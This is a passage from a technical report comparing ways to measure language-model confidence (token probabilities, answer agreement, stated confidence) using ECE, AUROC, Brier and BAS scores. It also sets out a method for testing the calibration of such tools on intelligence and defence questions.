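Here $c_{\text{verb}}$ is the stated confidence, $c_{\text{tok}}^X$ is the token score read after text $X$, and $y$ records whether the answer is correct. Moving from the bare question in the first row to the original prompt in the third changed the ECE gap by 0.287 on average, compared with a gap of 0.304 after the bare question. For AUROC, the change was 0.189 and the gap after the bare question was 0.145. Counting only flips that the confidence intervals support, the better signal flipped in 8 of the 20 pairings under both ECE and AUROC.

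The token score's average ECE is almost the same in all three rows, but the direction of the error depends on the context. After the bare question, the token score was lower than accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings. After the original prompt, it was higher than accuracy in all 20. If a model gets 30% of its answers right, a mean score of 0.15 is off by 15 points and a mean of 0.73 by 43. If it gets 80% right, the errors are 65 and 7 points. So which context gives the better-calibrated token score depends largely on how hard the questions are.

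A shift in the overall level of the scores can't explain the change in AUROC, which depends only on their order. An assistant asked a bare question tends to reply in a sentence, so the probability of opening with "Vladivostok" probably reflects mostly its style. Asking for only a short answer would remove much of that variation, so more of what remains would concern the fact. Kim and Kang's further tests fit this explanation. Adding such an instruction raised the token score's AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, while moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the reply barely changed it. Asking for a probability did not improve the ranking.

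The effect was at least as large in four bigger models of up to 72 billion parameters and weaker in models without post-training. When the models chose among lettered options, it nearly disappeared for four of the five, and the signal that did better under AUROC never changed. This problem therefore affects comparisons on multiple-choice tests less than comparisons on short written answers.

Accepting only exact matches to the official answer lowered measured accuracy by about 11 points. It also changed the ECE gap by 0.181 with the token score read after the bare question, but by only 0.005 with the score read after the original prompt.

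Stated confidence similarly depends on how an answer is worded. When the researchers inserted an answer and let the model write only the probability, the model gave the usual form of a correct trivia answer 11 points more confidence than another accepted form. It gave a correct answer only about 6 points more than another model's plausible wrong answer. An evaluator who asks a model to rate answers from elsewhere, such as a human analyst's, should expect the wording to affect the rating.

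These results change how to interpret the earlier findings. Tian and colleagues' study includes no token-probability score, though readers often take it to show that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities. Using the same prompt on small open models, Kim and Kang found that the token score had a lower average ECE than stated confidence after all three texts. Ni and colleagues read the token score after a prompt that asked for a short answer and a statement of certainty. That resembles the context where token scores rank answers best, so the token score's advantage might have been smaller after a bare question. Tao and colleagues also read the token score after a prompt that asked for confidence, so an unfavourable context probably doesn't explain why it did worse in their study.

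Kim and Kang also reviewed twelve published comparisons, which used fifteen scoring methods in total. Only eleven of the methods came with a full description of the text before the answer. Of those, six used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence and five used one that did. The review was targeted, so it doesn't show how common each practice is, but this difference in prompts explains how careful studies could disagree about the same signal.

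Kim and Kang say that no context is neutral and recommend using the prompt that produced the answer when a model scores its own answers. An evaluator who receives token probabilities with a vendor's reply gets that context automatically, because they describe the text the model has just written. Problems arise when the evaluator applies a threshold or correction taken from a different context. In the experiment, a recalibration curve fitted with one preceding text and applied with the other worsened the Brier score by 0.124 or 0.149, depending on the direction. Both figures are larger than the 0.074 difference between Models A and B in the first section.

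### How the choice of measure changes the winner

Even with the same answers and prompts, the best confidence signal can depend on whether it is judged by ECE or AUROC. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, asking for several guesses had the best ECE, while agreement among repeated answers had the best AUROC. In Kim and Kang's tests, the token score read after the question alone had the best ECE but not the best AUROC.

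A newer measure scores the decisions that a confidence figure would lead to. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*, imagine a user who acts on an answer only if its stated confidence is at least a threshold $t$. Acting on a right answer earns 1, acting on a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$, and not acting earns nothing. At a threshold of 0.9, one wrong answer costs as much as nine right ones earn, so acting pays only when the answer has at least a 90% chance of being right. The score for an answer with stated confidence $s$ averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

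$$U_{\text{right}}(s) = \int_0^s 1\,dt = s, \qquad U_{\text{wrong}}(s) = -\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s)$$

The Behavioral Alignment Score, or BAS, is the mean score per question. It can't exceed 1, it has no lower limit, and a user who never acts would score 0. The expected score is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 80% confidence, −2.05 at 95% and −3.62 at 99%, so a few very confident errors can outweigh many correct answers.

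ECE can miss such errors. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get half of them right. The first gives 80% confidence for every answer. The second gives 99% for 50 answers and 61% for the other 50, and gets half of each group right. Both have an ECE of 0.30 and an AUROC of 0.5, but the first has a BAS of about 0 and the second about −0.59.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had ECEs of 0.681 and 0.688 and ranked their answers about equally well. Llama's BAS was lower, at −2.97 compared with −1.26 for Mistral, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. All twelve models in the study had a negative BAS on SimpleQA, so a user who trusted their confidence figures would have done worse on average than one who never acted on an answer.

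Recalibration raised Llama's BAS to 0.02. This stopped the harm, but a score so close to 0 means the corrected figures gave the user almost no help in choosing which answers to act on. Asking for three guesses instead of one raised Llama's BAS to −0.25 and required no questions with known answers.

The uniform average over thresholds is better for a general comparison than for a particular agency's decisions. An intelligence service that never acts on less than 90% confidence does not need results for lower thresholds. Wu and colleagues include a weighting function that lets an agency count only the thresholds it would use.

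BAS has so far been used to compare forms of stated confidence, not the three signals. Extending it to the other two would need care because they often reach exactly 1. If 20 out of 20 answers agree and all are wrong, the penalty is infinite. Adding two imaginary answers, one matching and one dissenting, lowers the agreement to 21/22, or about 0.95, and the penalty to 2.14. An infinite penalty is also possible when the software rounds a token score to 1.00 or a model states 100%. The penalty for each such error is 3.62 if confidence is capped at 0.99 and 5.91 if it is capped at 0.999, so the evaluator has to choose the cap before seeing the results.

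For a fair comparison, the evaluator should probably recalibrate every signal on the same set of questions and test them all on another set. Otherwise one signal may look better calibrated only because someone adjusted it, as the token score did in Ni and colleagues' study.

### Comparisons of all three signals

Sun and colleagues come close to comparing all three signals on the same models. In 25 pairings of a model with a set of yes-or-no questions, they compared one stated confidence, the token score where available, and a combination of ten further replies to either paraphrases of the question or narrower sub-questions. The paraphrases stand in for answer agreement, but they also measure sensitivity to wording. Sun and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0.

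A formula fitted to the ten paraphrased replies ranked the cases better than the single stated confidence in 9 of the 25 pairings, and a formula fitted to the sub-questions did so in 4. The extra calls tended to help when the model's accuracy was below about 85% and to hurt when it was above 90%. For the two models that returned token probabilities, the token score ranked the cases slightly better than the stated confidence. The ranking measure partly rewards accuracy, so these results are weaker evidence of whether each signal detects the model's own mistakes.

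Extra calls gave operators many more thresholds to choose from. Stated confidence offered a median of six, compared with 228 for the combined sub-questions. Asking the model for three decimal places was no substitute for extra calls because it worsened the ranking in all six pairings tested.

Kim and Kang's review also lists a 2026 benchmark of long scientific answers by Müller and colleagues. One of its experiments includes stated confidence, P(True), a product of token confidences and agreement among ten samples. The title, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, indicates that Müller and colleagues favour agreement in meaning for long answers. Earlier, Xiong and colleagues compared text-only methods with three that need access to a model's internals. The three did better, but in the example given, the AUROC rose only from 0.522 to 0.605, and neither figure is far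 above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

These studies can't settle which signal is better calibrated for the leading closed models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 return no token probabilities, so outsiders can't compare those probabilities with repeated answers or stated confidence. They also can't check whether the probabilities cluster near 1 after reasoning, as they do in Qwen3, or whether averaging them over the hidden reasoning would predict errors better than stated confidence does. Nor can they run Kim and Kang's experiment on these models, because it requires inserting a fixed answer and reading its probability. Kim and Kang list closed models and reasoning before the answer among the things they did not test.

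Outsiders can still compare stated confidence with answer agreement on any of these models, though this requires repeated calls. The comparisons by Tian and colleagues and by Xiong and colleagues used models from 2023, which wrote far less reasoning before answering than today's models do. Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning may have improved stated confidence, and Althoubi's suggest that it may have made wrong answers more alike. Both changes would favour stated confidence, but their size in a closed model is unknown without a direct test.

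The table shows what each signal requires and how it tends to fail. Its figures come from different models and questions, so they can't be compared between rows.

| Signal | Access needed | Calls per question | Typical failure | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score of the answer | Token probabilities | 1 | Close to 1 after reasoning; changes with the text before the answer | Kim and Kang: AUROC of 0.757 after the original prompt, against 0.702 for stated confidence |
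| Average over the whole response | Probabilities of all tokens, including the reasoning | 1 | Some versions mostly measure length | Ma and colleagues: lower ECE than the answer-only average in all 15 pairings |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 2 | Leans towards "True" for the model's own answers | Kadavath and colleagues: answers scoring above 0.5 were right far more often than the rest |
| Answer agreement | Text, with some randomness in sampling | 5 to 20 or more | Misses errors that the model repeats | Farquhar and colleagues: average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) |
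| One stated figure | Text | 1 | Too high on hard questions; few distinct values | Tian and colleagues: GPT-4's ECE of 0.024 on trivia, against 0.078 for agreement |
| Several guesses with probabilities | Text | 1 | Can be too low on easy questions | Wu and colleagues: highest BAS of four prompting methods for all five models compared |
| Hedging rated by a second model | Text and a judge model | 2 | Depends on the judge; can mistake a badly formed reply for doubt | Tao and colleagues: lower ECE and higher AUROC than token scores or stated numbers across 80 models |

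## Testing stated confidence on defence questions

No study seems to have compared token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers and stated confidence on questions of intelligence, military planning or geopolitics. The few published measurements cover only stated confidence, so an agency that wants to compare it with answer agreement on its own subject has little work to start from.

### Published results on geopolitics

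The closest match is one part of *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (November 2025), which put 25 yes-or-no questions to four models at a temperature of 0. The questions came from prediction markets, dated from the first seven months of 2025 and covered subjects such as conflicts and trade. Each model received each question once with no background and once with up to ten news extracts that predated the question.

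| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy with news | Brier score with news | ECE with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 0.14 | 0.09 | 84% | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 0.32 | 0.36 | 80% | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.54 |

GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet look much better calibrated than the other two, but part of the difference may come from the prompt, which asked for YES or NO and a "confidence". If the researchers scored that number as the probability of YES, a model that wrote "NO, 0.85" because it was 85% sure of NO was scored as if it had given the event an 85% chance. GPT-4.1's results suggest that this happened. It got 22 of 25 answers right, so if it was at least 50% sure of each answer, its Brier score could be at most (22 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 25, or 0.34, but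 the published score is 0.40. The study's examples also include a correct NO at 0.34 and a correct NO at 0.85, so the models may have read the instruction in two ways. An evaluator can avoid the problem by asking for the probability that the event happens.

The news extracts raised the expected calibration error (ECE) for all four models, although with so few questions the smaller rises could be chance. In one example, a model gave 85% confidence that tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that called a rise likely, it changed its answer to yes, with 65% confidence. Reports that reach an intelligence service also contain plenty of rumour, so the evaluator should test the tool with the kind of documents the tool will read.

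Larger studies of forecasting cover many subjects. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on 1,367 resolved events. Their Brier scores fell between 0.18 and 0.22, and every selected model was better calibrated than the prediction market baseline. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. GPT-4.1 was close to perfectly calibrated up to about 70% confidence and much too confident above that. All the models forecast politics better than economics.

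Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, asked models including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash to forecast events in the 2026 Middle East conflict. They used 42 checkable questions, set at 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. The models gave a probability for each question, but the researchers treated the probabilities as secondary to the models' reasoning and said the questions were not a conventional benchmark.

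### Writing the questions

The best test questions come from the agency's record of what its analysts have asked, limited to those whose answers the agency now knows. The test should separate questions of fact ("Which brigade occupies the garrison?") from forecasts ("Will the state call up its reservists this month?"), since the model's stated confidence means something different in each.

Forecasting questions are hard to word. One of Li and colleagues' questions was "Could Iran attempt to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz?" The answer is yes whatever happens afterwards, because Iran could always try. To be scorable, a question needs an act, a deadline and a source, as in "Will Iran attack a commercial ship in the strait before 8 March, according to the shipping authority's log?" Li and colleagues gave every event at least a week to happen and counted it as a "no" if it had not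 happened by the time of writing, but they warned that some of these were only "not yet". Putting a deadline in the question removes that doubt. The model has to see the deadline, because most events are more likely to happen when given more time.

Forecasts should concern events that occur after the model's training data ends. Li and colleagues chose a war that began after the training data for all their models ended. With each question, they supplied up to about 120,000 tokens of news, all published before the moment in question. An evaluator also has to switch off web search, or the model may look up the outcome.

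*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable method for creating test questions on military knowledge. The team, from two Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, had a language model write questions from passages of US doctrine and official defence news. GPT-5 then rated each question for clarity and for whether the passage alone supported the answer. This left 2,638 of the 8,163 open-ended questions, along with 973 multiple-choice versions.

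An agency could apply the same method to its own manuals, on its own machines. It shouldn't rely on the published set alone, because the source documents are public and a vendor may have trained its model on them. A good score would then partly reflect memorisation.

### Fixing the prompt and settings

The wording of the confidence question can change the confidence a model states even when its answer stays the same. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, asked nine models short factual questions, then asked in seven ways how confident they were in each answer. They varied the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10), replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and offered a list of phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain", both lettered and unlettered.

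In an extreme case, the stated confidence for one GPT-4o answer about a children's television series ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. The average standard deviation across the seven wordings was about 5 points for GPT-4o, 10 points on average across all nine models and 25 points for the smallest, OLMo-2 7B. Changing the scale or the key word mattered less than switching from numbers to phrases.

Newer models' stated confidence may vary less with the wording of the prompt. *Look It Up* (2025) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 100 questions with two versions of the confidence instruction, and the two sets of figures correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. But the two wordings were very similar, and the correlation would have been perfect even if the second wording had raised every figure by ten points. Larger changes to the prompt can have larger effects. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert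 Forecasters*, a narrative prompt made two Claude Sonnet models so underconfident that they gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

The evaluator should use the prompt that the agency's tool uses, including any background instructions that analysts don't see. If the agency hasn't settled on a prompt, the evaluator can try several on a pilot set of about 50 questions, choose one, and leave those questions out of the main test. The evaluator should also report how much the results varied between prompts in the pilot, because the agency can expect a change of about that size if it later edits the prompt.

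The evaluator then records the dated model version, the reasoning effort, the temperature if the vendor allows a choice, the output length limit and any documents supplied with the question. The evaluator must also set the rules for grading and for refusals at this point. None of these should change until the test is over.

### Recording and scoring the replies

The evaluator sends each question 20 times in separate conversations, and every reply gives an answer and a probability. The probability in the first reply is the stated confidence, and the agreement is the share of the other 19 replies that give the same answer as the first. For example, if the first reply is "4th Brigade, 90%" and 12 of the other 19 also name the 4th Brigade, the stated confidence is 0.90 and the agreement is 0.63. The person who grades the answers shouldn't see either figure.

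Recording both signals matters because stated confidence may barely change when the answer does. Xia and colleagues measured how much more a model's confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Stated confidence scored 0.065, lower than random numbers at 0.091, while P(True) scored 0.229. When they asked Mistral's large model for the genre of *Amen*, a television comedy, its five sampled answers included drama and reggae, yet it gave four of them 95% confidence and the other 85%. They left answer agreement out of the comparison because their measures already depend on repeated sampling.

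For forecasts, the evaluator needs a different second signal, because repeated answers can agree on a probability that is wrong. The evaluator can average the 20 probabilities and check whether the average scores better than the first reply alone.

The evaluator calculates ECE, the Brier score and AUROC for both signals, before and after recalibration on a separate half of the questions. A Brier score also needs a reference point. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares each model's score with that of a forecaster who always gives the base rate, which is the overall share of events that happened. The comparison is often written as a skill score:

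$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{base rate}}}$$

According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, the best human forecasters typically have Brier scores between 0.15 and 0.20. But if only 20% of the events on a test happen, anyone who answers "20%" every time scores 0.16. A model that scores 0.14 on such a test has a skill of 0.125, meaning its score is 12.5% lower than that of the constant forecast. Warnings in intelligence work mostly concern rare events, so a low Brier score on them is easy to get and is little evidence of skill.

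The same study defines the overconfidence rate as the share of answers above a chosen confidence that are wrong. This may be the most useful figure in the report for an agency that acts only on answers above 90% confidence.

To compare the two signals, the evaluator needs an interval for the difference between their scores. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* uses a paired bootstrap to compare models, and the same method works for signals. The evaluator draws questions at random from the test, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, and computes the difference between the two signals' scores on it. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If it includes zero, the test hasn't shown that either signal is better.

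### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the tool states 90% on 120 answers and 96 of them are correct, which is 80%. A simple 95% interval for its true accuracy is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{120}}$$

or roughly 73% to 87%. The whole interval is below 90%, so the tool is overconfident at that level. A perfectly calibrated tool would do this badly less than once in a thousand tests. If the tool states 90% on only 30 answers and 24 are correct, the accuracy is still 80%, but the interval runs from roughly 66% to 94%. It includes 90%, so the result doesn't show overconfidence. It doesn't show good calibration either.

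The interval formula can be turned round to plan a test. For a stated confidence $c$ and a true accuracy $p$, the number of answers that gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap is about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{c(1-c)} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{c-p}\right)^2$$

| Stated confidence | 15 points too high | 10 points too high | 5 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 answers | 85 answers | 315 answers |
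| 70% | 75 answers | 170 answers | 675 answers |

These numbers apply to each confidence level separately. In the earlier invented example of 200 replies, 60% of the answers fell in the top level and 10% in the lowest. With the same proportions, a test of 400 questions would have 240 answers in the top level, enough to detect a ten-point gap, but 40 in the lowest, enough to detect only a very large one. The evaluator usually can't fix this by choosing different questions, because the model's stated confidence determines which level each answer falls in. A test of 400 questions can still reliably show whether the tool's high-confidence answers deserve trust, which is normally what the agency most needs to know.

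Repeating a question 20 times doesn't increase $n$. A set of 120 questions with 20 replies each gives a better agreement figure for every question but still only 120 independent tests of the tool, at most. Related questions reduce the number further. If one misjudgment about a ceasefire makes the tool wrong on four questions, they count for little more than one. With $m$ questions per event and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the effective number is

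$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3 within groups, 120 questions in groups of four are equivalent to about 63 independent questions. The interval around 80% then runs from about 70% to 90%, and the evidence of overconfidence is borderline. Li and colleagues' 42 questions all concern one war, so they would be a weak test of calibration even with perfect labels. The 25 geopolitics questions in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* are also too few. For a model that got 21 right, the simple interval runs from about 70% to 98%.

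### Repeating part of the test

To detect changes in the hosted model, the evaluator should set aside about 100 of the questions and rerun them every month or two with the same prompt and settings.

A change in accuracy is hard to detect with 100 questions. Suppose the tool gets 80 right in March and 70 in June, because 15 answers went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. If its underlying accuracy had not changed, a split at least that uneven among 20 changed answers would happen about 4% of the time, so a ten-point fall is only just detectable. Stated confidence gives an earlier warning, because every question contributes a figure. If each question's figure typically moves by about 8 points between runs, the average change over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the evaluator could detect a shift of two points. Such a shift doesn't show whether calibration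 got better or worse, but it is a good reason to repeat the full test.

The repeated questions should be about facts that don't change. Old forecasting questions are unsuitable because a newer model may have learned the outcomes in training. The evaluator might still keep a few to detect a change of model. If accuracy on last year's forecasts jumps from 70% to 95% overnight, the vendor has almost certainly replaced the model with one trained on later data.

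### An open-weight model as a reference

An evaluator can't see a closed model's token probabilities, but can find out how much they add in an open-weight model that the agency runs itself. The agency gives that model the same questions with the same prompt and records its stated confidence, how often its repeated answers agree, and its token scores for the answer alone and for the whole response.

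The evaluator then uses half of the questions to fit two formulas that estimate the chance that an answer is correct. One uses only stated confidence and agreement, and the other also uses the token scores. The evaluator applies both formulas to the other half. If the token scores lower the Brier score from 0.170 to 0.168, an evaluator without them loses very little on this kind of question, but if they lower it to 0.150, the loss is serious.

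One reference model isn't enough, because the relationship between the signals varies from model to model. In Xia and colleagues' tests, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.384 and the token score 0.280, but the difference between them depended on the model.

| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of token score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| GPT-4o | 0.258 | 0.264 |
| Mistral Large | 0.337 | 0.269 |
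| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.401 | 0.314 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 0.430 | 0.169 |

Stated confidence is slightly the better signal for Llama but far worse for OLMo, so an evaluator who used only one of them as the reference would reach a conclusion that depended on the choice. Testing three or four recent models from different developers would show how much the result varies on the agency's questions.

Whatever the range, no study seems to have tested whether it carries over to a closed model. The vendor's post-training strongly affects the figures a model states, and outsiders know little about it. The closed model is probably also larger and may reason for longer. If the token scores add almost nothing in all four reference models, the evaluator can reasonably guess that they would add little in the closed one, but should label this as a guess in the report.

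An evaluator could partly test the inference on a closed model that returns token probabilities, as Gemini 2.5 Flash apparently still did in August 2026. The evaluator would use the open-weight models to predict how much the closed model's token scores should add, then check the prediction. A correct prediction would support the method only modestly, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is older than the models an agency would now buy.

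The reference models have two further uses that depend less on inference. If they all give the same answer to a question and it differs from the answer key, someone should check the key. Their weights also never change, so a shift in a reference model's results between March and June must come from the evaluator's own software, prompts or grading. The evaluator can rule out these causes before blaming the vendor for a change in its model's results.

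### Tasks with many steps

Some tools work as agents, which search, read and act over many steps before they report. An agent's stated confidence can be too high for a single step and too low for its final result, or the reverse. In experiments published in 2026, Lin and colleagues asked the agent at every step how sure it was of the current action and how likely it was to complete the whole task.

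In one experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions that required several searches, with up to six steps each. At the first step, it underestimated its success rate by an average of 17 percentage points. Among the runs that reached the sixth step, it overestimated its success rate by 32 points. The error for all steps together was 0.125, which doesn't show this change from underconfidence to overconfidence because the early and late errors partly cancel. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested on the same questions in August 2026, succeeded more often (72% against 66%) but was overconfident at every step, and its overall error was 0.248, about twice that of Qwen2.5-32B.

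The second experiment used a simulated household in which an agent had up to 50 steps to complete a chore. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts and succeeded in 51%. The simulation's planning program showed whether each step had taken the agent further from its goal, so the researchers could score every step.

| Qwen3.5-9B | First ten steps | Last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the current step | 23 points too low | 31 points too low |
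| Forecast for the whole task | 12 points too low | 42 points too high |

In the runs where the agent made an error, its average confidence in the first wrong step was 86%, and only 10% of those runs succeeded. A simple formula based only on the number of steps taken predicted success better than the agent's forecast on all three measures. Long runs usually failed, and the agent's forecast didn't account for this enough.

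The models were mostly small, and household chores are far from intelligence work, so the sizes of these errors won't carry over, but the method will because it needs only text. An evaluator of an agent that reads 30 reports and then writes an assessment should ask for both figures, score each against its own outcome, and report early and late steps separately. A single correction fitted to all steps wouldn't be enough. When Lin and colleagues tried one, it nearly eliminated the average error but barely changed the overconfidence at the end of long runs.

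### From examination questions to real ones

In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test built from Brazilian university entrance exams, more than 90% of the answers that models gave with high confidence were correct. An agency shouldn't expect the same accuracy from its own tool, because an examination question has one settled answer and a model has probably trained on thousands like it.

Many intelligence questions are never resolved, and those that are may be the easier ones. For example, analysts may never learn whether a military exercise was a rehearsal for an attack. Suppose the tool states 90% confidence in each of 120 forecasts, but only 80 resolve, and 72 of those are correct. Accuracy on the resolved forecasts is 90%, matching the stated confidence, but accuracy on all 120 could be anywhere from 60% to 93%, depending on the other 40. The evaluator should report this range along with the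 accuracy on resolved forecasts.

Some checks don't require the correct answer, such as Xia and colleagues' measures of how confidence responds to new wordings and new answers. The evaluator can also ask in separate conversations for the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't. If the replies are 80% and 45%, at least one must be wrong, because they add up to 125%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a similar check on multiple-choice questions by adding up a model's confidence in all four options, which should total 100%. Failing such checks reveals a problem before the outcome is known, but passing them doesn't show that a tool is calibrated, because a model can be consistent and still wrong.

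A model trained on public text may state 95% confidence that a garrison is occupied when a classified report shows that it is empty. If the agency can't send such questions to the vendor, it can put them to the open-weight reference models on its own machines, together with unclassified questions of the same kind. If the reference models' ECE were 0.10 on the unclassified set and 0.25 on the classified one, the closed model's good result on unclassified questions would probably overstate its calibration on classified ones, although nobody seems to have tested this inference either.

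Foreign-language material needs its own questions for the same reason. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that one model had 43% accuracy and an ECE of 0.24 in German, but 4.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.41 in Arabic. The study uses the models' internal representations, so stated confidence could behave differently.

Questions with several defensible answers, such as which course of action a commander should choose, are the hardest to score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider how to define confidence and correctness for open-ended text an unsolved research problem. Test builders often avoid this problem by discarding such questions. Park and colleagues' filter kept 32% of their open-ended questions overall, but only 17% of those about the implications of military events, which are probably the closest to what analysts ask.

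An agency can use a panel instead. If five officers independently judge a recommendation and three would accept it, the evaluator can score it as 0.6 rather than mark it right or wrong. A stated confidence of 90% then has a squared error of 0.09, whereas a majority vote would have counted the answer as correct and given an error of 0.01. This measures whether officers would accept the advice, and a plan that all five accept can still fail. For firmer evidence, the evaluator can also test the parts of a plan that have definite answers, such as the time a brigade needs to cross a river or the fuel it will use on the way.
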